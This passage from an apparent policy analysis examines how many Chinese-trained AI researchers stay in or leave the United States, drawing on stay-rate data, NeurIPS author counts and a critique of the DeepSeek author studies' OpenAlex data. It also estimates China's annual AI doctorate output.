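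Enrolment is a more up-to-date indicator than doctorates, because most people who completed doctorates in 2020–23 had started between about 2014 and 2019. Simon (2026) reports that Chinese enrolment in American higher education, at all levels, peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Unless students from China have become much more likely to go on to a doctorate, the number of doctorates they earn should start to fall in the second half of the 2020s.

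*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from the European think tank Interface, reports that arrivals of Chinese students in the United States fell by a further 26 percent in a year. It also compares where AI workers were in April 2024 and September 2025, using 1.6 million career profiles gathered by the company Revelio Labs, mostly from public sources. The share of the AI workforce that had trained in China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent in the United States, from 15.3 to 10.8 percent in Singapore, and from 6.2 to 4.5 percent in France. Over the same period, the Indian-trained share in the United States rose from 15.6 to 19 percent.

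The declines are not enough to show that Chinese workers are going home in growing numbers, which is how Interface interprets them. If departures alone had caused the American decline, more than a quarter of the Chinese-trained AI workers in the country would have left within seventeen months, whereas the group Sheehan and Zhuang tracked took six years to lose half that proportion. The same decline could have happened with no departures if the total AI workforce had grown by 38 percent and none of the new workers had trained in China. Fast hiring of people from India and elsewhere probably explains a good part of the decline.

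Interface also could not check whether the missing workers were in China, because its data come from professional networking sites that few people there use, and it left the Chinese workforce out of the comparison. It also counts a much broader group than the conference studies do, including people in non-technical jobs who have an interest in AI. Stan reports that among top researchers in America, the share with Chinese first degrees instead rose four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Ordinary software firms may well be hiring fewer Chinese graduates while leading research laboratories, such as Google's, hire more.

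### How the American share could fall while most people stayed

The conference counts and the follow-up of the hundred authors are consistent if old authors are counted separately from new ones. Suppose NeurIPS had 1,000 authors in 2019 and 4,000 in 2025, which matches the fourfold growth in papers. In 2019, about 16 percent of authors had first degrees from China and worked in the United States, while 11 percent had such degrees and worked in China. By 2025, the first share had fallen to about 14 percent and the second had risen to about 39 percent.

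At the rates Sheehan and Zhuang found, 139 of the 160 researchers who were in America in 2019 stay, 16 go to China and five go elsewhere. To keep the example simple, we assume that everyone who was in China in 2019 stays there and that everyone from 2019 is still publishing in 2025.

| Authors with Chinese first degrees | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Working in the United States** | 160 | 560 |
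| There since 2019 | | 139 |
| New authors | | 421 |
| **Working in China** | 110 | 1,560 |
| There since 2019 | | 110 |
| Moved from the United States | | 16 |
| New authors | | 1,434 |

The 16 who moved are 0.4 percent of the 4,000 authors in 2025. If all of them had stayed in America, China's share would have been 38.6 percent instead of 39. Almost all of China's gain came from people who were not yet NeurIPS authors in 2019.

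The new authors also changed the balance between the two countries. In 2019, 59 percent of the Chinese-origin authors in the two countries worked in America, compared with 23 percent of the new authors in 2025. America still gained 421 new authors, far more than the 21 it lost, and the number of Chinese-origin researchers there more than tripled. Its share of all authors fell because the number in China grew fourteenfold.

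Without the assumption that everyone keeps publishing, the old authors would matter even less. The other simplification is more important, because some of the 1,434 new authors in China will have studied abroad and returned before their first NeurIPS paper, and the example doesn't distinguish them from people who never left. Still, it shows that researchers already established in America in 2019 contributed almost nothing to the shift. The Hoover Institution describes two separate problems for American policy: some researchers train in America and leave, while China produces others "at an unprecedented scale" who never go there.

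This means that the people a joint project led from America could most easily recruit would mostly have stayed in America anyway. Few of them already leave, so better terms could prevent at most a few departures.

### Whether more will go back later

The high stay rates would be misleading if researchers tended to return to China in mid-career, because many recent graduates counted as staying would later leave.

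Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* suggests that this is happening. It uses career histories on OpenReview to group nearly 11,000 Chinese AI researchers by the year of their doctorate. It concludes that researchers settle on whether to return seven to ten years after graduation, and that more recent graduates are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs. The graduating classes grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2023, so most people in the sample have not yet reached that point.

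The sample includes only people who published at one of three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, which may exaggerate how many return late. Of two people who finished doctorates in America in 2012, one might become a professor in Shanghai, keep publishing and be counted as a returnee, while the other joins an American company, stops publishing before 2020 and is left out. The sample will overstate the share of returnees in older classes if people who go home are more likely than those who stay to hold academic posts. They were slightly more likely to do so in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, where five of the ten who went to China became professors, compared with 40 of the 87 who stayed.

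The official rates allow a more direct test because they cover roughly the same classes five and ten years after graduation. NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2010 and 2005* (2018) reports that 85 percent of the Chinese graduates of 2010 were still in the United States after five years. For the classes of 2010–12, the rate after ten years was 81 percent, so perhaps four in a hundred left in the second five years. The classes from around 2012 show no loss, with 83 percent in the United States after five years and 85 percent after ten. For graduates from around 2005, the rate rose from between 85 and 89 percent to 90 percent. No one can join a class after it graduates, so the increases must reflect sampling error, small differences in which years the surveys covered, or people who left and came back. Still, the rates are too steady for large numbers of graduates to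 have left after the fifth year.

Corrigan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 2017 survey. Chinese and Indian graduates who left America mostly did so right after graduating, whereas those from other countries left more gradually. Those later departures may also explain why departures doubled between the fifth and the tenth year in Shvadron and colleagues' data, which cover all nationalities. Immigration status probably helps keep people in America. A majority of the Chinese graduates had permanent residence within about six years, and most later became American citizens.

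These figures cover people who reached mid-career when returning to China usually meant leaving the best AI research behind. That has changed, and the graduates of 2017–19 will be ten years past graduation around 2028, with better offers from China than any earlier class had. If they leave at the usual rate for Chinese graduates, the share who have left will rise from 17 percent to perhaps 20. If the share doubles, as it did among publishing scientists of all nationalities, it will reach 34 percent. The lower figure seems more likely for people who already have green cards and families in America, but nobody has the data to settle it.

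The same uncertainty applies to the hundred authors from 2019. If they keep leaving at the rate of the past six years, about 76 of them will be at American institutions in 2031. If the rate doubles, about 66 will be. Most would still be in America even then, but another 21 people with long experience there would have left.

### What returnees pass on

A few returnees could matter a great deal if they teach others what they learned abroad. The best evidence on this comes from other sciences. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026) of over 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in the most selective journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The researchers inferred from names which authors were probably ethnically Chinese,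 and counted those who moved from a foreign institution to one in China as returnees. Some of these people may have grown up outside China, in Malaysia or California for example, so this definition is looser than one based on where people earned their first degrees.

The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, for a total of nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States. The 2004 figure is almost certainly too low. The records begin in 2003, so a scientist who returned in 2004 counted only if they had published a paper from abroad in one of these journals in the previous year or so, whereas someone who returned in 2022 had almost two decades to publish one. The number of Chinese scientists abroad also grew. A large rise in returnees is therefore compatible with a stay rate that has barely moved since 2011.

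Ru and colleagues then looked at scientists in China who wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time. They chose scientists who already had co-authors abroad, to separate the effect of the returnee from the general benefit of working with foreigners. The quality of these scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year of the joint paper and by about 15 percent three years later. One additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of roughly 17 percent among colleagues who had never worked with a returnee.

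The last result is the hardest to interpret, because a department that is already improving can more easily attract people from abroad. The effect on co-authors is more convincing, though returnees may also choose partners whose work is already improving. If even half of that effect is real, know-how spreads well beyond the returnees themselves.

Between 2003 and 2022, stronger Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return to China, relative to weaker ones. Chemistry accounts for nearly all of that change. Shvadron and colleagues found that graduates who stayed in America had been slightly more productive and more widely cited in their first five years than those who left. The two results are compatible because those who leave can still be weaker on average even as the strongest scientists become more likely to return.

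Nobody has yet repeated Ru and colleagues' study for AI. The effect could be smaller in AI because researchers post most of their papers and much of their code online, where people in China can read them as soon as people in the United States can. It could be larger for work that companies keep secret. A returning chemist brings experience of running a good laboratory, while an engineer returning from a frontier AI company may know which expensive training methods worked.

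If about 14 percent of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference had Chinese first degrees and worked in America, they numbered about 3,600. If they moved to China at the same rate as the hundred authors, around 60 would go each year. A project that paid well and offered secure visas might persuade many of those 60 to stay, and inclusion probably has its best chance of influencing individuals in this group. But those who left anyway would join about 10,400 NeurIPS authors already working in China, and evidence from chemistry, physics and the life sciences suggests they would be teaching some of those authors within a year.

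## Who built DeepSeek and other Chinese models: evidence from author lists

Most authors at conferences such as NeurIPS have never trained a large model. The technical reports that AI companies publish with their models are a better guide to who has frontier experience, because they list the staff who did the work. Researchers have studied DeepSeek's reports most closely. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded a hedge fund, started the company in Hangzhou in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

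### Two rounds of one study

For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), a joint study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zegart and Johnston looked up the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. For each researcher, they listed every institution in the database by date, going back as far as 1989. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

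OpenAlex takes a person's institutions from the addresses printed on their papers, so an affiliation can mean a degree, a job or a three-month visit.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
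| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| Authors of every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 | 10 |

Not all of these authors are researchers. Of the 197 people on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance, which is about a quarter of the list. DeepSeek also keeps crediting people after they leave, so the rise from 223 to 356 authors doesn't mean that its staff grew by 60 percent.

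The share of authors who had only ever been at Chinese institutions, the main finding in 2025, fell slightly in the second round, although the Hoover Institution says that most of the 2025 findings have "sharpened". The second round has 70 more authors with known affiliations than the first, including 34 more who had only been in China and 31 more with American ties. If the records are right, about 44 percent of the net additions had American experience, compared with 24 percent of the original group.

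There are two reasons to doubt that DeepSeek's hiring has changed that much. One is that the number of authors with no known affiliation rose from 22 to 85. In the first round, Zegart and Johnston judged that the authors with profiles but no affiliations were probably junior, because they averaged fewer than five papers each. If all 85 have worked only in China, the China-only share is 65 percent.

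The other reason is the Key Team, whose members are authors of every paper studied. Going from five papers to seven could remove members but not add any, and the team had 31 both times, so they are almost certainly the same people. Yet the number who had only been at Chinese institutions fell from 14 to 10. One or two may have published from a foreign address in the meantime, but a change in the database seems more likely. The Hoover Institution also gives the team's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the 2025 study gave it as 501.

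### Why 70 percent is not a return rate

In a summary of the first study, Johnston and Zegart write that nearly 70 percent of the authors with American ties now work in China. They call American training a launchpad rather than a destination. The update's figure of 70.3 percent covers all authors who had moved between countries, whether or not they had been to America.

The sample includes only people who worked on a DeepSeek paper, nearly all of whom live in China. The many Chinese researchers who went to America and stayed had almost no chance of being counted, so neither figure measures the share of Chinese researchers who go home.

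A study of DeepSeek's staff can't show what share of Chinese graduates return from America, because all the American-trained employees it counts have already returned. Suppose 1,000 graduates go to America, 100 return, and DeepSeek hires 20 of those. The study would show that all 20 had returned, and it would show the same if 500 had returned instead of 100. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem in their cohort study by choosing 100 people before any of them had left America, and 87 stayed.

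The same objection applies to the update's finding that the time people spent in America didn't predict whether they returned. Such a relationship would be very hard to see in a group selected for working on a Chinese company's papers.

The 70 percent figure is low enough to need explaining. Zegart and Johnston place 15 of DeepSeek's authors in the United States in 2025 and another 15 in other countries, including Panama and Poland. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. Some of these people may be former interns or outside collaborators, and OpenAlex may be slow to record moves. But the current employers listed include Boston Children's Hospital and Health First, an American healthcare company, which suggests that the database has confused DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name.

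### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex uses machine learning to decide which papers are by the same person. The model uses the name, co-authors, institutions, topics and citations, plus a personal identifier if the researcher has registered one. OpenAlex acknowledges on its *Disambiguation* help page that the process sometimes merges several people into one profile. The risk is higher for Chinese names because many that are written with different characters are spelled the same in Latin letters.

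Two tests suggest that the problem is serious. In *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*, Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared databases with the publication lists of 825 Chinese scientists. Accuracy ranged from 51.2 percent for OpenAlex to 85.2 percent for the best database. Few of those scientists probably worked on AI, so the error rate for DeepSeek's authors could be quite different. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) also found that OpenAlex often credited people with papers by others. They found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhang Zhiguo, probably those of three different people.

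Zegart and Johnston also collected their data at an unlucky time, in February. In October 2024, Priem (2024) had told OpenAlex's users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* about new matching errors that the organisation expected to fix in January. Such errors had not disappeared by the second round. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) reported a profile that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher.

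About a dozen of the 65 American institutions in the 2025 study are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Pfizer and the MD Anderson cancer centre in Houston. Long careers in such places don't fit what is known about DeepSeek's hiring. A headhunter quoted by KrASIA said the company wants people with three to five years of experience at most and often rejects those with more than eight. Yet Zegart and Johnston link one author, whom they list only as B. Zhang, to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022.

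Members of the Key Team can be checked individually. Zegart and Johnston count eight members with American affiliations and name eight such people. The table compares these people's OpenAlex histories with biographical details from three sources: Exovera's company profile, *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025); College Towns' survey of the staff's degrees, *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*; and 冯's article on people who have left, *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026).

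| Key Team member | American link in the OpenAlex data | Biographical details |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Several moves between China and the US | Bachelor's and master's at Zhejiang University |
| Guo Daya | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Bachelor's and doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University |
| Xie Zhenda | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | Bachelor's at the University of Science and Technology of China, doctorate at Tsinghua |
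| Zhu Qihao | Carnegie Mellon University | Doctorate at Peking University |
| Shao Zhihong | University of Michigan | Bachelor's at Beihang University, doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Wang Peiyi | Boston College, still in the US | Doctorate at Peking University |
| Wang Bingxuan | Moved to the US and stayed | DeepSeek technical staff, then Tencent from late 2025 |
| Li Jiashi | University of California, Santa Barbara | Not known |

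Some of these links may be real visits, since someone with a Chinese doctorate could still have spent a term in Michigan. Liang's almost certainly isn't, because an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes him as someone who "has always maintained a local background". Xie's eight years also look wrong. Optica is an optics research society, so his profile probably includes the career of a physicist with the same name. He is one of the nine long-stay researchers whom the study presents as evidence that America trains China's AI leaders.

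Guo's case is a different kind of error. His OpenAlex history includes Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom, but according to Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026), he did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing. The database seems to have recorded the wrong Microsoft lab. Tech Buzz China still tags him as a returnee, though it lists no foreign degree or job.

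One false foreign entry is enough to remove a person from the China-only group, so merged profiles make DeepSeek look less home-grown than it is. Other errors have the opposite effect, because OpenAlex sometimes splits one career between two profiles, and someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing has no foreign entry for it. Judging by the eight cases, merging is the bigger problem, so the true China-only share is probably above 53.5 percent.

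Merged profiles also weaken the studies' conclusions about researchers' quality. The Hoover Institution describes the 80 authors with American ties as the most accomplished in the sample, with an average of 4,108 citations. But adding another researcher's papers to a profile raises its citation count and often adds a country. American experience and high citation counts would then be correlated in the data even if they were unrelated.

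Zegart and Johnston also use citations to argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had claimed. The staff's median was 249 citations, not far below the 338 they found for people who wrote a report on OpenAI's o1, and a median is harder to distort than an average. Still, several important contributors were clearly beginners. KrASIA reports that three core authors worked on DeepSeek's paper on mathematical reasoning as doctoral interns. The Korea Times (2025) names two people the company credits with key innovations in its attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words in a text to one another. One of them, Zeng Wangding, had started a master's degree only in 2021.

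### How home-grown DeepSeek is

Liang has said that no one on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. In January 2025, Exovera reported that the whole company had 139 research and development staff in China and no returnees. Zegart and Johnston found foreign affiliations for 90 of the 201 authors they could trace. These statements refer to different groups and different kinds of foreign experience, so they conflict less than they seem to.

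The R1 paper lists 18 core contributors. College Towns looked for their degrees and found them for 12, all of whom had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. According to Tech Buzz China, the company's core researchers all had a Chinese education. So the claim holds for the core team's degrees, as far as anyone has been able to trace them.

Some DeepSeek researchers studied abroad. Pan Zizheng and Liu Xingchao, who worked on a DeepSeek model that handles images, earned doctorates at Monash University in Australia and the University of Texas at Austin, respectively. Another DeepSeek author had been a visiting student at Stanford. Such people seem to be a small minority. The much larger count of authors with foreign affiliations is made up of this group, people who spent only a short time abroad, and errors. Of the 49 authors with American ties in the first study, 31 had only one year in the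 United States.

College Towns also looked at who had supervised the few staff members who named their advisers. Most of these advisers had also trained in China. Two at Peking University had earned their doctorates there in the late 1990s, and Huang Minlie of Tsinghua had earned both his degrees at Tsinghua. The list is short and includes professors with doctorates from Tokyo, Singapore and California, but at least some of DeepSeek's staff learned from teachers trained in China. China needs such teachers if its pool of researchers is to renew itself.

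These researchers came from different institutions. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of 211 authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the academy includes 153 affiliated institutions across the country. Peking University came next with 21 authors.

Foreign influence on DeepSeek came mostly from inside China. The strongest overseas link that Tech Buzz China found among the researchers it tracks is to Microsoft Research Asia, whose staff is mainly Chinese. Guo and Xie both trained there, Xie as an intern. An American company taught Chinese researchers in Beijing for years without their having to emigrate, and neither stay rates nor counts of returnees measure this training.

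### Who leads the other laboratories

No one has published a comparable study of another Chinese company's authors. The available evidence is mostly biographies of leaders, who are more likely than their staff to have unusual backgrounds.

Several leaders did train or work in America, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put Wu Yonghui in charge of Seed, its model-building unit. Wu had been a vice-president at Google DeepMind, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏已离职*. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, earned a doctorate at the University of Colorado and held senior research posts at IBM.

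Others built their careers at institutions in China. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, and Tech Buzz China's *Fast context for a fast-moving field* credits one of the company's leading figures with founding the university's knowledge engineering laboratory in 2001. Jiang Daxin, founder of the Shanghai company StepFun, was chief scientist at Microsoft Research Asia, and Tech Buzz China's *Lab directory* says StepFun has the highest concentration of people from there. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, studied at Beijing Normal University and Peking University and then worked at DeepSeek.

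Much less is known about the staff under these leaders. Tech Buzz China found evidence of Chinese schooling for about 63 percent of the researchers it tracks at Chinese laboratories. It may have found no information on some of the others, so the true share is probably higher. The teams can be small. The newsletter Interconnects counts 177 contributors to Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, and more than 3,000 to Google's Gemini 2.5, though companies differ in how generously they give credit.

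Researchers have reached ByteDance's Seed team by different routes. Huang Wenhao earned a doctorate at Peking University in 2015, worked at Microsoft Research Asia and a Beijing research institute, co-founded the start-up 01.AI and joined Seed in 2024. Cai Tianle earned two bachelor's degrees at Peking University and went to Princeton for a doctorate, with internships at Google DeepMind and Apple among others, before announcing a move to ByteDance in April 2025. That move doesn't prove that Cai returned to China, because Seed also has staff in the San Francisco Bay Area.

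Both have since left. DoNews' *字节Seed研究员蔡天乐离职* reported Cai's departure in November 2026, a few weeks after the news about Huang. They were part of a larger movement. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed in a year and about 30 of them joined Tencent. One of the 30, Feng Jiashi, had led Seed's basic research on vision and now runs Tencent's work on models that combine text and images. A recruiter quoted there thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training, the long, expensive first stage of building a model.

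DeepSeek's staff have moved in the same way, though in smaller numbers. 冯 lists four well-known researchers who left between November 2025 and April 2026, all for Chinese employers. Luo went to Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan to Tencent, Ruan Chong to a self-driving company and Guo to ByteDance. All four are on the Key Team list, so at least 13 percent of the people who worked on every major DeepSeek paper now work elsewhere. 冯 adds that departures have become rare since DeepSeek raised outside money.

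Moves like these probably do more to spread tacit knowledge within China than returnees do. Many of the 60 or so NeurIPS authors who might move from America to China each year will never have worked on a frontier model. Seed, a single team that builds such models, lost more people than that in a year. Even if someone hired away the whole Key Team, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi would already be using part of what its members know.

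### Chinese-trained staff in American laboratories

American laboratories also depend on Chinese universities, which taught about two-fifths of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo to staff announcing Meta's superintelligence laboratory named eleven recruits. Seven had first degrees from universities in China, several of them from Tsinghua. Eleven people chosen for an announcement are not a representative sample, but the list shows that a company able to hire almost anyone hired largely Chinese-origin researchers already in America.

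Zegart and Johnston's method would give the opposite result for those seven than it did for DeepSeek. All seven studied in China, moved to America and now work there, so the data would show that America kept every Chinese researcher it trained.

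## How many AI researchers China trains each year

China probably awards a few thousand AI doctorates each year, and the companies that compete for DeepSeek's staff can also hire these graduates. Nobody knows the exact number, because the Ministry of Education's yearly bulletin counts doctorates in all subjects together. Estimates range from about 600, counting only people who have published at a leading conference and posted a full career history, to about 6,000 on a much looser definition.

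### Undergraduate degrees in AI

Until 2018, Chinese universities could not offer AI degrees separate from computer science. That year the Ministry of Education issued its *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018), which set goals for AI teaching up to 2030, and approved AI degrees at 35 universities. By 2026 more than 600 offered them, Zou reports in *Universities cater to AI study demand* (2026). The Ministry's bulletin for 2025, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), lists 1,278 ordinary undergraduate universities, so about half now offer AI degrees.

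Few of the new courses are at the best universities. MacroPolo's *How Realistic Are Chinese University AI Ambitions?* (2023) counted more than 2,300 AI programmes that had started since 2018, only 350 of them at elite institutions. (The total is so far above 600 presumably because one university can run programmes in several related subjects.)

Some of the growth also comes from renaming existing programmes. The education research institute MyCOS told China Daily that universities often form an AI school by merging their computer science, big data and automation programmes. *Universities rush to offer AI majors* (Zou, 2025) describes one such school in Changsha, which has 60 teachers for 1,400 undergraduates and 280 graduate students, or 28 students per teacher. The national average at ordinary universities is 17.

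Undergraduate AI degrees have so far added almost nothing to the supply of researchers. The first students began them in 2018 and graduated in 2022. A doctorate usually takes another four to six years, so even the fastest of these students are only now finishing their training. Nearly everyone who finished an AI doctorate by 2025 must have done their undergraduate degree in another subject.

Some university presidents doubt that a specialised degree is the best preparation. Fang Fuquan of Capital Normal University calls AI a technology rather than a science and worries that students will neglect mathematics and physics. Jin Li of Fudan University points out that AI models change every few months, so what graduates learned may be obsolete. If they are right, the 600 universities will mainly produce people who can use AI at work.

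Expansion at the strongest universities is likely to matter more for research. 央视新闻's *多所本科高校宣布扩招 AI智能类成新增专业风口* (2026) reports that the "Double First-Class" universities, an elite group with priority state funding, will add more than 100,000 undergraduate places between 2026 and 2030. According to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026), this year's new places are mostly in AI, chips, new materials and similar subjects. The increase equals 2 percent of the five million students who enter ordinary undergraduate courses each year, but future NeurIPS authors are far more likely to come from this group than from other universities. Students who start in 2026 and go on to a doctorate will finish it in about 2034 to 2036.

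### Graduate study and the growth in doctorates

Most Chinese students who go into AI research now stay in China for graduate school. The Economist found that about three-fifths of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies at home. Of those with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 percent had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

These figures suggest that roughly five in six of China's researchers trained entirely at home. Out of 100 authors with Chinese first degrees, about 60 went to graduate school in China and 40 went abroad, and 11 of the 40 came back. Sixty-eight of the 100 now work in China, and subtracting the 11 who came back leaves about 57 who never left to study.

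The universities they attended have grown quickly. The Ministry reports that, across all subjects, 112,900 people earned doctorates in China in 2025 and 201,600 began one. Total doctoral enrolment was 753,600, nearly double the 389,518 of 2018.

The growth has exceeded a well-documented forecast. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021), published by Georgetown's CSET, predicted that China would award 77,179 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2025, including medicine and agriculture. That was almost twice the American number. The forecast took the number of students who entered doctoral programmes in a given year and assumed that 93% would graduate six years later, as in the recent past.

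The table compares the forecast with an estimate of the actual figures. The estimate assumes that STEM subjects kept their 2019 share of all doctorates, 79 percent. The 2022 total comes from Statista's *Number of graduates from master's and doctor's degree programs at public universities*.

| Doctorates awarded in China | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 62,578 | about 82,000 | 112,900 |
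| STEM, as forecast in 2021 | | 55,396 | 77,179 |
| STEM, actual or estimated | 49,498 | about 65,000 | about 89,000 |

By this estimate, the forecast was about a sixth too low. It would have been right for 2025 only if the STEM share had dropped to 68 percent, lower than any share Zwetsloot and colleagues report since 2000.

A narrower definition gives nearly the same result. Zwetsloot and colleagues also forecast doctorates in "science and engineering", which leaves out medicine in China and includes some social science. They expected 45,153 in 2022, and NCSES puts the actual number at 53,000. They thought America would stay ahead by this measure until 2023, but China had already passed it.

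One likely reason for the error is that they allowed six years for a doctorate, although they noted that most Chinese students finish in three to five. When intake grows every year, a shorter doctorate means that each year's graduates come from a more recent, larger intake, so there are more of them.

ITIF's *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) puts average growth in STEM doctorates since 2000 at about 9 percent a year in China and 3 percent in the United States. China's growth came in two bursts. The number of STEM doctorates more than tripled between 2000 and 2007, when the government approved hundreds of new doctoral programmes, then grew by only about 4 percent a year during the 2010s. Since 2019, doctorates in all subjects have grown by about 10 percent a year.

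In October 2024 the Communist Party and the government issued a joint directive to expand doctoral education further and strengthen it in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, as 齐鲁晚报 reported in *提升博士专业学位授权点占比* (2024). The directive also calls for a larger share of programmes to offer professional doctorates, which are more practical than research degrees, so not all of the extra graduates will have trained as researchers. Even without further expansion, the students who started in 2025 should earn between 175,000 and 187,000 doctorates by about 2031, if they complete their degrees at the rates Zwetsloot and colleagues found.

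### How many of the doctorates are in AI

Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective have come closest to a direct count of new AI doctorates. They used OpenReview profiles to group 10,969 researchers by doctoral year. The class of 2000 has 16 people, the class of 2015 has 164, and the class of 2025 has 1,480, of whom 596 earned their doctorates in China.

The ninefold growth in ten years arises partly because the sample includes only people who published at three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Someone who finished in 2025 was a doctoral student for most of that time and probably had to publish in order to graduate. Someone who finished in 2015 had to be still publishing at least five years later, and many people who join companies stop publishing. If half of the 2015 class had stopped, its true size would be 328 and the growth would be four and a half times. For the two classes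 to be equally large, eight in nine of the 2015 graduates would have to be missing from the sample, which is hard to believe. The growth of the conferences has also made it easier for recent graduates to qualify.

The sample is also limited to "Chinese-affiliated" researchers. It can't show whether China's classes have grown faster than those of other countries, which must also have grown a good deal in a field that was expanding everywhere. The restriction may also affect the finding that 79 percent of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. If people needed a Chinese address on a recent paper to be included, some who left after their doctorates will be missing and the true share will be lower. (This 79 percent is not comparable with the 68 percent that The Economist found among NeurIPS authors, which starts from the first degree.)

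The strongest evidence against a self-renewing pool is that only 40 percent of the 2025 class trained in China. *The Economist*'s figure of three-fifths is compatible with this because it covers all graduate study, including master's degrees, and many people take a master's in China before going abroad for a doctorate. Some of the other 884 may have profiles that don't make clear where they trained. Still, foreign universities were probably training a large part of China's best young researchers as late as 2025.

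The figure of 596 almost certainly undercounts AI doctorates. About 10,400 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference worked in China, nearly as many people as in the whole OpenReview sample, which covers three conferences over six years. The sample must therefore omit most of the people it could have covered, including students who have not yet finished and anyone with an incomplete profile.

A higher estimate comes from Digital Science's count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China. According to *The Economist*, 47 percent of them, or about 24,000, are students. If all were doctoral students who took four to six years to graduate, between 4,000 and 6,000 would finish each year. Some are surely master's students, so the number of doctorates is probably lower. Even 6,000 would be only about 7 percent of the STEM doctorates China awarded in 2025, so the universities could move many more students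 into AI from other subjects.

### Why counts of researchers differ so much

Digital Science counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 220,520, nearly sixteen times as many, because its much broader category of "authors and inventors" includes people who have released datasets or models as well as those who publish research. Only 42 percent of the Americans on its list have doctorates.

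The AI Index is also Fortune's source for the claim that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. Stanford HAI took its figures from the company Zeki, whose data cover only talent outside China. The claim therefore means that the United States is ahead of India, with 50,460, and Germany, with 48,520, and it doesn't conflict with the counts that put China first.

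| Count | Who is included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, scaled up from Carnegie's sample | Authors of papers at one conference | 10,400 | 8,700 |
| Digital Science | People active in AI research, including students | 51,000 | 14,000 |
| AI Index 2026 | People who have produced research, datasets or models | Not covered | 220,520 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If both are right, more than 60 percent of all active AI researchers in America had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025, compared with about 20 percent of those in China. The American share is implausibly high for a single conference, even though American researchers may well aim for the top conferences more often. Digital Science's criteria probably miss many researchers in the United States, perhaps because those researchers publish only occasionally. If so, China's lead by this measure is smaller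 than it looks.

An office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in China and the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data compiled a list of the 100 leading AI scientists, which Peng describes in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field's global top*. They started with nearly 200,000 researchers worldwide who had written more than 96,000 papers in leading journals and conferences between 2015 and 2024, and scored each by number of papers and citations. Fifty of the 100 work in China and 20 in the United States, and half of those 20 are of Chinese descent.

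The UNIDO pool of 200,000 is large because it includes ten years of authors, some of whom have since left the field. The scoring favours senior professors with big laboratories, whose names appear on many papers a year, and like the conference counts, it misses engineers who publish little. The scores are fair evidence that China has many productive senior academics, who can supervise doctorates, but much weaker evidence of who can build a frontier model.

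### Who teaches the new doctorates

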